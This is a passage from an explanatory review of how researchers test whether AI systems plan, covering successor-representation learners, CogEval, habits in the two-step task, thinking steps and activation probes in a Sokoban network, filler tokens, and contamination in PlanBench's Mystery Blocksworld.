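where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. It ends the first phase with V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1. Since it never starts from state 1 or 2 during the second phase, these values stay as they are, and it chooses wrongly after both swaps. Neuroscientists call this learner model-free, because it has no model of its environment.

An intermediate learner uses the successor representation, a table M of predictions about which states will follow which. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to state s′ that the learner expects if it starts in state s. Later visits can count for less, by a factor γ for each step, but here γ is 1. The learner also keeps a list r of the reward in each state. It multiplies the two:

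V = M r, or for a single state, V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′).

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) credits this formula to Peter Dayan. On the small map, the row of M for state 1 is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), because a journey from state 1 visits states 1, 3 and 5 once each. The row for state 2 is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1). Multiplying each row by the rewards (0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 1), entry by entry, and adding the results gives V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 1.

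After the reward swap, the reward list becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 10). The old rows give V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, so the learner correctly chooses state 2. After the transition swap, it corrects the rows for states 3 and 4, which it has revisited, but not those for states 1 and 2, so it still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5 and chooses wrongly.

The third learner, called model-based, stores only single links and rewards, and works out where each path leads when it has to choose. After the transition swap, it traces 1 → 3 → 6 to a reward of 1 and 2 → 4 → 5 to a reward of 10.

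| Learner | What it stores | V(1) and V(2) after the reward swap | V(1) and V(2) after the transition swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Expected reward for each choice | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Expected future states, and rewards | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Full model of the environment | Single links, and rewards | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

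Only the full-model learner works through the alternative routes when it chooses. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) notes that researchers have traditionally treated success after either swap as a mark of model-based learning. But success after a reward swap is weaker evidence than this implies, because the successor representation is enough to explain it. Tolman's latent learning may not require a full model either, since *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) models it with the successor representation.

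A learner that uses the successor representation can also fail when only the rewards change. Suppose state 3 has two doors and the learner has always taken the better one. Its row for state 1 then predicts visits to what lies behind that door, but not the other. If a large reward appears behind the other door, the learner will find it from state 3 but still undervalue state 1. This test, called policy revaluation, is useful because the links between states stay the same. After a transition swap, a learner might fail just because it is slow to learn the new links.

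People changed their preferences after both the reward swap and the transition swap, but more after the reward swap. They found policy revaluation about as hard as the transition swap. A mixture of the successor representation and a full model fitted their choices best. A moderate miss rate therefore doesn't rule out planning, since people seem to combine planning with stored predictions.

### CogEval

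In CogEval, Momennejad and colleagues turned these experiments into written puzzles. One puzzle describes a lobby with doors to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds 50 dollars. The model has to say which room it would enter first. In the reward version, room 5 turns out to hold 100 dollars. In the transition version, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Other versions add a shortcut or block the usual route.

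The researchers combined 15 such tasks with six maps and three settings, such as rooms in a building or ties between people. They ran each prompt at three levels of randomness, 30 times per level on the OpenAI models and once per level on the others. The abstract names eight models, but the results cover nine. The average scores below are for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
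|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal one step away | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Goal three steps away | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Models did worst on maps made of dense clusters of rooms, where they invented doors, took unnecessarily long routes or went round in circles. More than 20% of GPT-4's four-step plans contained an invented door. GPT-4 failed to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away in all 30 attempts at the lowest randomness setting, and succeeded at most 10% of the time at higher settings. Yet models could correctly list which rooms were connected, so they had the facts they needed.

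The models did worse on a branching map with 7 locations than on one with 12 locations arranged in parallel lines, so the size of the map does not explain these failures. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did better when the prompt spelled out whole routes because they then only had to retrieve a route and change one step. On the larger maps, the prompt gave only single links. The paper concludes that the models had no "out-of-the-box" ability to plan.

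The revaluation scores are harder to interpret than the failures on clusters. A model that guesses between two rooms is right half the time, and several of the scores are close to that. CogEval also didn't measure how often models change their answer when the best plan stays the same. Every task that altered the map or the rewards required a new solution, so a model with the rule "if anything changes, pick the other room" would have done well on the two-room puzzles. A fairer test would include changes that don't affect the best choice, such as raising the chest in room 5 from 10 to 20 dollars when that leaves the best room the same.

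The scores also lack the pattern that people showed. GPT-4 did only slightly better on reward revaluation than on transition revaluation, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 1 did slightly worse on reward. This isn't surprising, because people learned the map gradually, before the change, whereas a language model can read the original map and the change together and calculate the answer from scratch. Stored predictions would produce the low scores on policy revaluation, but performance depended so heavily on the map that those scores could have another cause.

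With an added prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4's score rose from 0.56 to 1.00 on the ordinary shortcut task, but was only 0.50 when the shortcut was a portal to any room.

### How newer models store a map

CogEval tested the models of 2023. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) bears on the same question for more recent models, though it examines their internals and uses much smaller problems. It tested 11 models with publicly available weights from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relationship that followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters generally answered correctly.

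The researchers then tested whether a model combines the links as it reads them or only when a question requires it. They ran a second prompt in which Beth is Alice's mother instead of her daughter, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the second relationship, including Carol's name, from this prompt into the first. If those activations had encoded Carol's position in the whole family, the model should have called her Alice's sister. Instead, the models mostly treated her as Alice's granddaughter. The models had apparently stored "Beth has daughter Carol" as a separate link and combined it with "Alice has daughter Beth" when they had to answer the question.

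This is closer to the full-model learner than to the successor representation, because a model that stores links separately can respond to a change in one of them without revising a stored summary of the whole route. In some conditions, however, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards the other prompt, which suggests that the models also stored some combined information. The task did not require search, since the models only had to follow two links to the only possible answer.

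### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues argued that a learner can acquire a habit that reacts to changes just as a planner would. They were criticising the two-step task, which many neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from habit, but their objection applies to all such tests.

In each round of the game, the player chooses action A or action B. Action A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b 30% of the time. Action B reverses these odds. In either state, the player makes a second choice, which may win a reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) explains that the chances of winning drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

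The informative rounds are those with a rare transition. Suppose the player chooses A, lands in b against the odds, and wins. A learner that stores a value for each action will credit A and choose it again. A planner will conclude that b has become more valuable and that B is the more reliable way to reach it. If it now values a at 0.4 and b at 0.6, the calculation is

value of A = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

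value of B = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

and the planner switches to B. Researchers therefore look for players who repeat their choice after a win that followed a common transition but switch after a win that followed a rare one.

Akam and colleagues simulated players that show this pattern without planning. One, called "reward-as-cue", learns four rules: after a win in a, choose A; after a loss in a, choose B; after a win in b, choose B; after a loss in b, choose A. These rules don't include any information about where A and B lead. They work because a win in a makes it more likely that a is currently the richer state, and A is the better choice when it is. Only the last round affects this player's choice, so a tester can still detect it by checking whether earlier rounds also have an effect, as they do for a planner.

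The "latent-state" player is harder to distinguish from a planner. It uses all its wins and losses to estimate which state is currently richer, then follows a fixed rule: choose A if it is a, and B if it is b. Earlier rounds affect its choices much as they affect a planner's, and on a simplified version of the task it won as often as a planner. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting complete mathematical models of each player to data from ten simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds each. A person typically plays about 200 rounds.

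The simplified version exists because planning barely helps in the original. In simulations, a player with stored action values won 55.8% of rounds and a planner won 55.7%. When the common transition was made more common (80%) and the difference between the two states larger, the player with stored action values won 59.4% and the planner 64.9%. But these changes made the standard analysis unreliable, because even the player with stored action values, which ignores transitions, now seemed to respond to them.

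The false signal arose because this player, when confident, usually makes the better choice and will probably repeat it. The better choice also leads more often to a win after a common transition or a loss after a rare one. The player therefore tends to repeat its choice after the events that should encourage a planner to do so. Adding a variable to the analysis for whether the last choice was the better one removed the false signal.

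The objection also matters for claims about language models. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) analyses a model called Centaur on the two-step task and says that solving the task requires an internal representation of how actions lead to states. The simulated habits are counterexamples to this claim, at least if "solving" the task means producing the planner's pattern of choices.

### Making habits harder to learn

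Akam and colleagues doubt that such habits explain most of the results on people, because participants usually know the structure of the game in advance and play too few rounds to discover the regularities that the habits depend on. Testers of language models can't rely on either point, because they rarely know how much practice a model had on similar problems during training.

A better remedy is to change the transitions as well as the rewards. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) describes a version of the game in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that A usually leads to b. The rule "after a win in a, choose A" then fails half the time, but a planner that tracks the transitions can adapt.

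A more elaborate habit could still cope if it had a response for each combination of the richer state and the current direction of the transitions, which makes four situations instead of two. In general, n facts that can each take two values produce 2^n situations. A building with 20 doors, each open or locked, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 layouts. If a model adapts correctly to random layouts of this building, it is very unlikely to have stored a separate response to each. But one general rule can cover many layouts, as the recipe for clearing towers did in Blocksworld.

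Akam and colleagues also suggest using recordings of brain activity when behaviour cannot show whether a subject is planning. The equivalent for an AI system is white-box access. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to find food, water and safety in a large simulated landscape, with no built-in model of how the landscape worked. The agents explored in loops, then returned to food patches they had found earlier. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say it would be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent was planning its route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple heuristic.

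The researchers trained a separate network to read the agent's internal state, and it predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy. They regard this as a strong sign of planning. However, an agent that followed regular habits without planning would also be predictable, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban, where altering the agent's plans changed its moves.

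The opposite error is also possible. Akam and colleagues mention proposals that some play that looks habitual comes from planning over whole sequences of actions. If a player chooses "A, then left" as a single unit and wins, it may repeat the sequence whatever transition occurred. A tester would record a missed change, even though the player had planned.

### Checks without an answer key

The tests so far require the tester to know the best plan for both versions of a problem. The tester can't know it when the problem is too hard for anyone to solve or the model is better at it than any human. But some answers must be consistent with one another whatever the best plan is, and the tester can check whether they are.

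In a chess position where neither side can still castle, for example, reflecting the board from left to right doesn't affect who is winning. If an engine estimates White's chances at 70% on one board and 40% on its mirror image, the tester can tell that at least one estimate is wrong without knowing which. According to *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), earlier researchers, including Fluri and colleagues (2023), studied consistency checks on game-playing AIs that outperform people.

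Forecasts pose the same difficulty, because nobody can score them until the events happen. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it won't, the two forecasts contradict each other. Someone who paid those prices for two bets, each worth 1 if it wins, would spend 1.15 and always get back 1. Researchers can use this guaranteed loss, known as arbitrage, to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is.

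*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied such checks to a language model before and after further training. The arbitrage measure improved by 15% overall, and violations involving the probability that two events both happen fell by 75%, but consistency between an event and its negation got worse in places. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, since a model that answers "50%" to every question always gives an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%.

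Route problems allow similar checks, even on a map too large for the tester to solve. The tester asks the model for the shortest route, then closes a corridor that route does not use. If the model's answer was the only shortest route, it still is, so any change is an error. The tester then closes a corridor that the route does use. The model must now give a different route that is no shorter than the old one, because closing a corridor never creates a shortcut.

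A model that always follows the right-hand wall could pass most of these checks. Closing a corridor that it never enters leaves its route unchanged, and closing one on its route sends it another way. Comparing route lengths would catch it only if a closure happened to put it on a shorter route. That route was already open before the closure, so the tester would know, without solving the maze, that the model's first answer was not the shortest.

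## Does extra computation help, and what does an improvement prove?

A model that plans should make better decisions when it has more time, because it can examine more possible futures before acting. Extra time should not help a model that maps each situation straight to an action, because it has nothing left to compute once it has found the action. A tester can therefore run the same problems with and without extra computation and compare the scores. For a game-playing network, the extra time usually consists of thinking steps, rounds in which the network sees the same position again but cannot move.

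### How much should extra time help?

Suppose a player has b possible moves at each step and examines every sequence. Looking d moves ahead takes about b^d positions, so a player who can examine N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b.

If each position allows b moves, each doubling of computation adds log 2 / log b moves to the search depth, however deep the search already is. With b = 4, a search of 1,024 positions looks five moves ahead, and sixteen times the computation (16,384 positions) adds only two more moves. In chess, where b is about 30, the same sixteenfold increase adds less than one move.

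This prediction applies to a search that runs forward and examines positions one at a time. A search that starts from both ends and meets in the middle examines about 2 × b^(d/2) positions. For a ten-move route with b = 4, that is 2,048 positions instead of about a million. Sixteen times the computation lets this search find routes four moves longer. A network that updates every square of a board at once can gain even more from extra computation. If information spreads one square per round, doubling the rounds doubles the distance it travels.

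Testers normally measure the share of problems solved, not depth. Let F(d) be the share of test problems that need at most d moves of lookahead. If extra time takes a searcher from depth d to depth d + Δ, and it solves everything within reach, the score rises by

F(d + Δ) − F(d).

The gain from extra computation depends on the test set as much as on the model. For example, it might let a model look seven moves ahead instead of five. If 40% of the problems need at most five moves and 45% need at most seven, the model's score rises from 40% to 45%. If every problem needs exactly six, its score rises from 0 to 100%.

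### Sokoban with forced pauses

The best-studied example is the Sokoban-playing network in which Bush and colleagues found internal plans. It is a DRC, a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has a memory that lasts from one move to the next, but its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure.

Guez and colleagues proposed three behavioural marks of planning: coping with unfamiliar situations, learning from relatively little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. The DRC did well on the first two. After training on levels with four boxes, it lost 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, whereas an earlier network designed for planning had lost 34%. When they restricted training to 10,000 levels, the DRC did 6.5% worse on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5% for a smaller version.

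Neither result is strong evidence of planning, because good heuristics can also generalise and some are quick to learn. A large network with no memory between moves solved 96% of the standard test levels, close to the DRC's 99%.

To test for the third mark, Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. They used medium-difficulty levels, discarding any that a smaller network with its memory wiped at every step could solve in ten attempts. The pauses helped the DRC solve about 5% more of these levels, but did not help a simpler recurrent network, a fully connected LSTM. Memory alone is therefore not enough for a network to benefit from a pause; it must also have learned a computation that makes further progress when given more steps.

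In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found almost the same effect. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but performance dropped slightly beyond 16 steps.

The extra time helped mainly by preventing early mistakes. The agent earns a small reward for each box it puts on a target, which favours placing the nearest box first, even where that makes the level unsolvable. On levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. In one of these levels, without the thinking steps, it started with the wrong box and then blocked another box's route while trying to recover. With them, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

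Longer pauses were not always better. On one level from another collection, the network succeeded with 0 to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more. Another level required 128 steps. A tester who tries only one pause length could therefore miss a benefit or mistake a harmful delay for an inability to plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the network with the search program A*. If the network searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* had to examine more positions. They report no such correlation, although they mention a weak one "toward the end" in the caption of the relevant plot. So the network probably does not imitate this version of A*, which estimated the remaining work from the distance between each box and its nearest target. The network could still search with a different estimate, or examine many positions in parallel.

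### An agent that makes time for itself

The same network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this "pacing" and argue that the network learned to do it because it needed time to finish its plan.

The circles occurred mostly in the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage. Six forced thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. In another test, when the network was about to walk in a circle, the researchers made it stand still for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had after circling for 30 steps or more, which is as long as a typical solution. So walking in a circle usually achieved no more than standing still.

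In another experiment, the researchers trained new networks that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the networks stood still, while the total time they spent circling or standing still stayed roughly constant. Some circles may still have been accidents, but these results are hard to explain if most were.

Pacing is useful to a black-box tester because it is visible from outside, but it complicates the thinking-time test. A network that already takes extra time when it needs it has less to gain from a forced pause, so the 4.7% improvement probably understates how much the network depends on extra computation.

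### Levels that punish haste

Bush and colleagues designed levels on which a short-sighted agent would always fail. A box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor. The agent has to push the first box out of the way, push the second box onto its target, and then come back for the first.

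They made 25 such levels and rotated or reflected each one to produce 200. Their DRC solved none of these without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority with them. The gain on medium levels was 5%, so the measured benefit depends heavily on the choice of problems. Most medium levels were either solvable without thinking steps or too hard even with them, while most corridor levels were solvable only with them.

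To test directly why the pause helped, Bush and colleagues edited the network's activations on these levels to insert part of the plan that it had not had time to form, such as a step into the corridor. With the right edits and no pause, the network could solve levels it would otherwise have failed. So the missing part of the plan was enough to explain the failures, at least on those levels.

### What the network does with the time

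Both groups used probes to see what changed during the thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues' most successful probe predicted, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box from it. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, was 86.4 out of 100. The probe could predict more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. The plans it revealed became longer and more accurate with each thinking step.

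The researchers also edited the activations to see whether the agent would follow the altered plan, and it did in 49.3% of cases on average. Many edits failed because the new direction would have trapped a box against a wall, and the network did not push it there. When the researchers tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the figure rose to 82.5%.

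A second probe, which predicted the agent's own path, shows why this check matters. Its F1 score was a respectable 72.3, but editing the activations it relied on changed the agent's behaviour in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count.

Bush and colleagues tested their edits on levels where the agent normally took a short route, and the edits were meant to make it take a longer one. Edits to the third layer succeeded in 98.8% of levels for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. Edits of a similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. These levels were simpler than the ones Taufeeque and colleagues used, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

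The researchers agreed that the network forms plans, improves them and acts on them, but disagreed about whether it searches. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. They had seen it replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held several plans at once, gave each a value and chose the one with the highest. Bush and colleagues thought that it did evaluate its plans. In some levels, it first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected one because the other could reach only that target.

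Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) provided more detailed evidence in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined the network's weights as well as its activations and worked out much of the procedure. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. They identified 59 of these as "path channels", in which a high number on a square means, for example, "push the box right from here". When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37.

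The network builds a route in roughly four stages:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target as possible parts of a route.
2. At every round of computation, it extends these fragments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It prefers to continue in a straight line and turns when it has to.
3. Where a fragment runs into an obstacle, the network puts a negative number there. The same weights that extend routes then carry the negative number back along the fragment and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative. The researchers describe this as a form of backtracking.
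4. Where two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activation wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, until one became slightly stronger and suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for the suppression, both routes stayed active. This is evidence that the model represented alternatives at the same time and had a mechanism for choosing between them, which the 2024 study had looked for without success.

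It is less clear whether the network estimates the outcome of each route, as the definition of search requires. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path's activation to an estimate of the path's value, because targets strengthen the activation and obstacles weaken it. But the activations don't reflect the length of a route, even though the network loses points for every step. The network tends to take the shorter of two routes because that one connects box and target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one. They still consider the network a mesa-optimizer, which seems defensible if strengthening open routes and erasing blocked ones counts as evaluation. Someone who requires an explicit comparison of predicted scores could reasonably disagree.

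### How well did behaviour predict the mechanism?

Guez and colleagues correctly inferred from the 5% gain that the network had learned a procedure that works out its plan over many similar steps. Bush and colleagues found further support when they examined copies of their network saved every million steps during early training. The benefit from thinking steps emerged along with the internal plans, and copies with more accurate plans benefited more.

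The test was much less informative about which procedure the network used. Its scores didn't show whether the network worked from one end or both, or whether it compared routes. They also didn't fit the formula for a step-by-step search, which predicts that more time always adds some depth. Taufeeque and colleagues modified the 2024 network to accept larger boards and gave it long zigzag corridors. It solved these up to 15 by 15 squares but failed at 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it had.

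In 2025, the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a level of 40 by 40 squares. They explain that this change helped it keep longer routes stable, so a lack of time was evidently not the problem. A tester who saw only the flat results on the larger zigzags might have concluded that the network did not plan, when in fact it had trouble maintaining a long plan.

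The test can also miss planning. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network with no memory between moves, so it can't use thinking steps. A probe could still read the network's future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5, and the plan improved from layer to layer within a single forward pass. Another of Bush and colleagues' networks had memory but gained only 0.8% on medium levels from five thinking steps. It also represented its future moves, and editing those representations could redirect it.

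Even for one network, the gain can shrink as its play improves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of thinking steps emerged early in training, then eventually plateaued on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. They suspect that the network had become better at judging when to take extra time on its own. More time does not help a planner that has already finished or that pauses without prompting.

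### Improvement without search

A model could gain from extra time without searching, as a procedure for solving mazes shows. In a maze with no loops, the procedure marks every square that has only one open neighbour as a dead end, except the entrance and the exit. It then treats the marked squares as walls and repeats. Each round shortens every dead-end passage by one square, until only the route from entrance to exit remains.

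A network that did this would improve with every thinking step until it had removed the longest dead end. It would also end up with a plan, since the remaining squares form a complete route. But it would never have compared two routes or estimated where either one led. So a gain from extra time is evidence that a model computes something in repeated steps, and showing that those steps are a search requires further evidence.

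The tester can check how the gain from extra computation depends on the problem. Dead-end filling takes as many rounds as there are squares in the longest blind passage, however many passages there are, while a player who explores passages one after another needs more time for each additional passage. If the tester adds passages without lengthening any, and the model needs more thinking steps, that is evidence against dead-end filling. If the number of steps doesn't change, the model could be filling dead ends or exploring all the passages in parallel, as the Sokoban network does with its routes.

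### Longer chains of thought

The obvious way to give a language model extra computation is to let it write more before it answers. This often helps, as it did for GPT-4 on CogEval's ordinary shortcut task and for GPT-OSS-120B in four-in-a-row.

Such gains are weak evidence of internal search, because the model can search in the text it writes. They are also not clear evidence of lookahead in that text, since looking further ahead did not explain the wins in four-in-a-row.

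Repeated attempts can produce a similar improvement without any lookahead. Suppose a model guesses a route at random, is right with probability p, and can recognise a correct route when it checks one. After k independent attempts, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p, the chance that a single independent attempt succeeds, is 5%, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed 56% of the time, and at least one of 64 will succeed 96% of the time. A plot of this score against the amount of text would rise steeply, although the model never got better at choosing a route. If the model generates the routes, checks where they lead and picks a good one, it is searching in writing, which counts as search under the definition used here. The model has not searched if a tester's program collects the attempts and picks the best.

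To separate the two explanations, a tester can compare one long chain of thought with many short, independent answers from which a checker picks the best, using the same total number of tokens for each method. If the long chain does better on the same problems, repeated guessing doesn't explain the whole gain. The Sokoban tests largely avoid this difficulty because the network could not try out moves during its thinking steps, and a wrong push afterwards was often irreversible.

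### Filler tokens and repeated problems

A tester can give a model extra computation without letting it write down its reasoning by inserting filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, between the problem and the answer. The filler contains no information about the problem, but the model computes activations at each filler token and can use all of them when it produces the answer.

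In early tests, extra computation alone did not help ordinary language models. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and found that it did no better than when it answered immediately. This suggested that the model benefited from the content of its reasoning and not merely from the extra tokens.

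Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to use filler tokens. They trained a small model on problems such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With filler tokens, the model solved problems it could not solve when it had to answer immediately. It learned to do this only with training examples designed to break the problem into parts that the model could work on in parallel.

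By late 2025, some general-purpose models could use filler without such special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had models answer fairly easy competition mathematics problems immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Filler tokens raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. So the negative result of 2023 no longer holds for all models, and a tester can't assume a model does nothing useful while it produces or reads irrelevant text.

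These experiments used mathematics problems, so they don't show that the models were planning. Filler tokens also add a different kind of computation from the Sokoban network's thinking steps. Each thinking step continues from where the last one stopped, so ten steps allow a calculation ten times as long. Filler tokens let a transformer do more calculations in parallel, but they don't lengthen its calculation in this way because the number of layers stays the same. A model could use them to evaluate several routes at once, but they should not help it follow a single route much further.

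Filler tokens could also help with tasks that don't involve choosing between alternatives. Someone adding a long column of figures benefits from space to write down subtotals, and a model may similarly use the activations at filler tokens to store intermediate results. This extra memory would improve its score on many planning puzzles whether or not it compared plans.

Repeating the problem might also improve a model's answer without any additional lookahead. A language model reads from left to right, so it may process the first links in a maze description before it reaches the goal. On a second reading, it already has the goal and can pick out the relevant links as it reads them. A tester can check for this by stating the goal first. If repetition then stops helping, the earlier improvement probably came only from reading the problem better.

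### Separating comparison from memory

The path-star puzzle with points on its nodes could help distinguish extra memory from a comparison of plans. Suppose the puzzle has eight arms of four nodes each, and the model must immediately name the first node of the most valuable arm. In a second version, the model receives the same list of links and points but must give the combined value of all eight arms. Both versions require the model to use all 32 numbers, but only the first requires it to compare routes.

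The tester would run both versions with different amounts of filler. If filler improved both scores equally, more room for arithmetic would be enough to explain the gains. If it helped much more with choosing an arm, and the advantage grew as the tester added arms, it would be more plausible that the model was comparing routes in parallel. The two versions would need to be about equally hard without filler, since a model that already scores close to 100% on one has little room to improve.

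## Could the score reflect puzzles the model has already seen?

A planning test is informative only if the model works out its answers during the test. But developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes published planning tests, worked solutions and lessons on how to solve them. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. The model may have seen the same problem, the same type of problem, or a method that solves every problem of that type.

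### The same problem, the same type, the same recipe

If a test problem and its solution appeared in the training data, the model may simply recall the solution. The obvious defence is to generate new problems, and the comparison also gives a rough idea of how much the model recalled. Suppose it remembers the answers to a fraction c of the published problems and solves a fraction s of the others. Its score on the published test is then

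c + (1 − c)s,

but on new problems of equal difficulty it is only s. A model that scores 80% on the published test and 60% on the new problems has probably recalled about half of the published answers.

A new problem may be one the model has already seen with the names changed. In Blocksworld, for example, five blocks can form only 501 different arrangements of towers, which gives about 250,000 pairs of start and goal. Most of these differ only in how the blocks are named, and ignoring the names leaves about 2,100 distinct problems. A model that has practised on several thousand random five-block problems has therefore probably seen most of them.

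Larger problems rarely repeat, but the model may still have been trained on others of the same type. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a language model on problems from ten planning domains. (A domain is a type of problem with its own objects and rules, such as Blocksworld.) They used 40,000 problems with solutions and removed duplicates so that no test problem had appeared in training. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems from the same ten domains, but for none of the 500 problems from two other domains. A tester who used only new problems from the original ten would have mistaken it for a capable general planner. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how well larger models transfer what they learn.

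A model may also have read about a general method for solving the puzzles. In Blocksworld, a well-known method is to move every block to the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This works for any number of blocks without search. A textbook can describe it in a sentence, so a model may know it without having trained on any solved problems.

Obfuscation guards against familiar types and recipes. The tester replaces every meaningful name with a random string but leaves the rules alone. "Unstack the red block from the blue block" might become "k7q x2 x9", and the prompt would explain when the model may use k7q and what it changes. This makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which treats names only as labels. A model that relies on remembered phrases about blocks should do worse, but one that recognises Blocksworld from the structure of its rules can still apply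 the recipe.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the idea of disguising a puzzle to a 1998 planning competition, where Drew McDermott wanted to check that the competing programs did not depend on a particular subject.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of planning tests for language models, first released in 2022. Its best-known part is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose solutions take 2 to 16 steps. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them after seeing one worked example. The collection also includes disguised versions of Blocksworld, known as Mystery Blocksworld, which replace the original names with misleading words or random strings.

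Without a worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems, one problem with misleading names and none with random names. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* concluded that the model was probably matching patterns, because a model that was reasoning should still solve the problems when the names change.

Newer models improved on the ordinary problems but hardly at all on the disguised "Mystery" problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that without a worked example, the best conventional language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but only 0.8% of the Mystery problems. No conventional model reached 5% on the Mystery problems, even with an example. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary that translated the disguised names back, its score rose only to 10%.

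Results changed in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the Mystery problems. By then, the published disguise could have been in the training data, so Valmeekam and colleagues made a new one from random strings. The model solved 37.3% of the problems in the new disguise.

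The fall from 52.8% to 37.3% might reflect contamination, but the researchers also changed the prompt format, and random strings may be harder to work with than words. Either way, memory of the published disguise can't explain 224 correct plans written in new names. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports similar results for Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane, where o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of a newly disguised version. The model was much weaker on longer problems, solving only 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps.

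### New problems for newer models

The most thorough test of this kind combines both defences and uses much larger problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised in 2026 to include newer models), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps.

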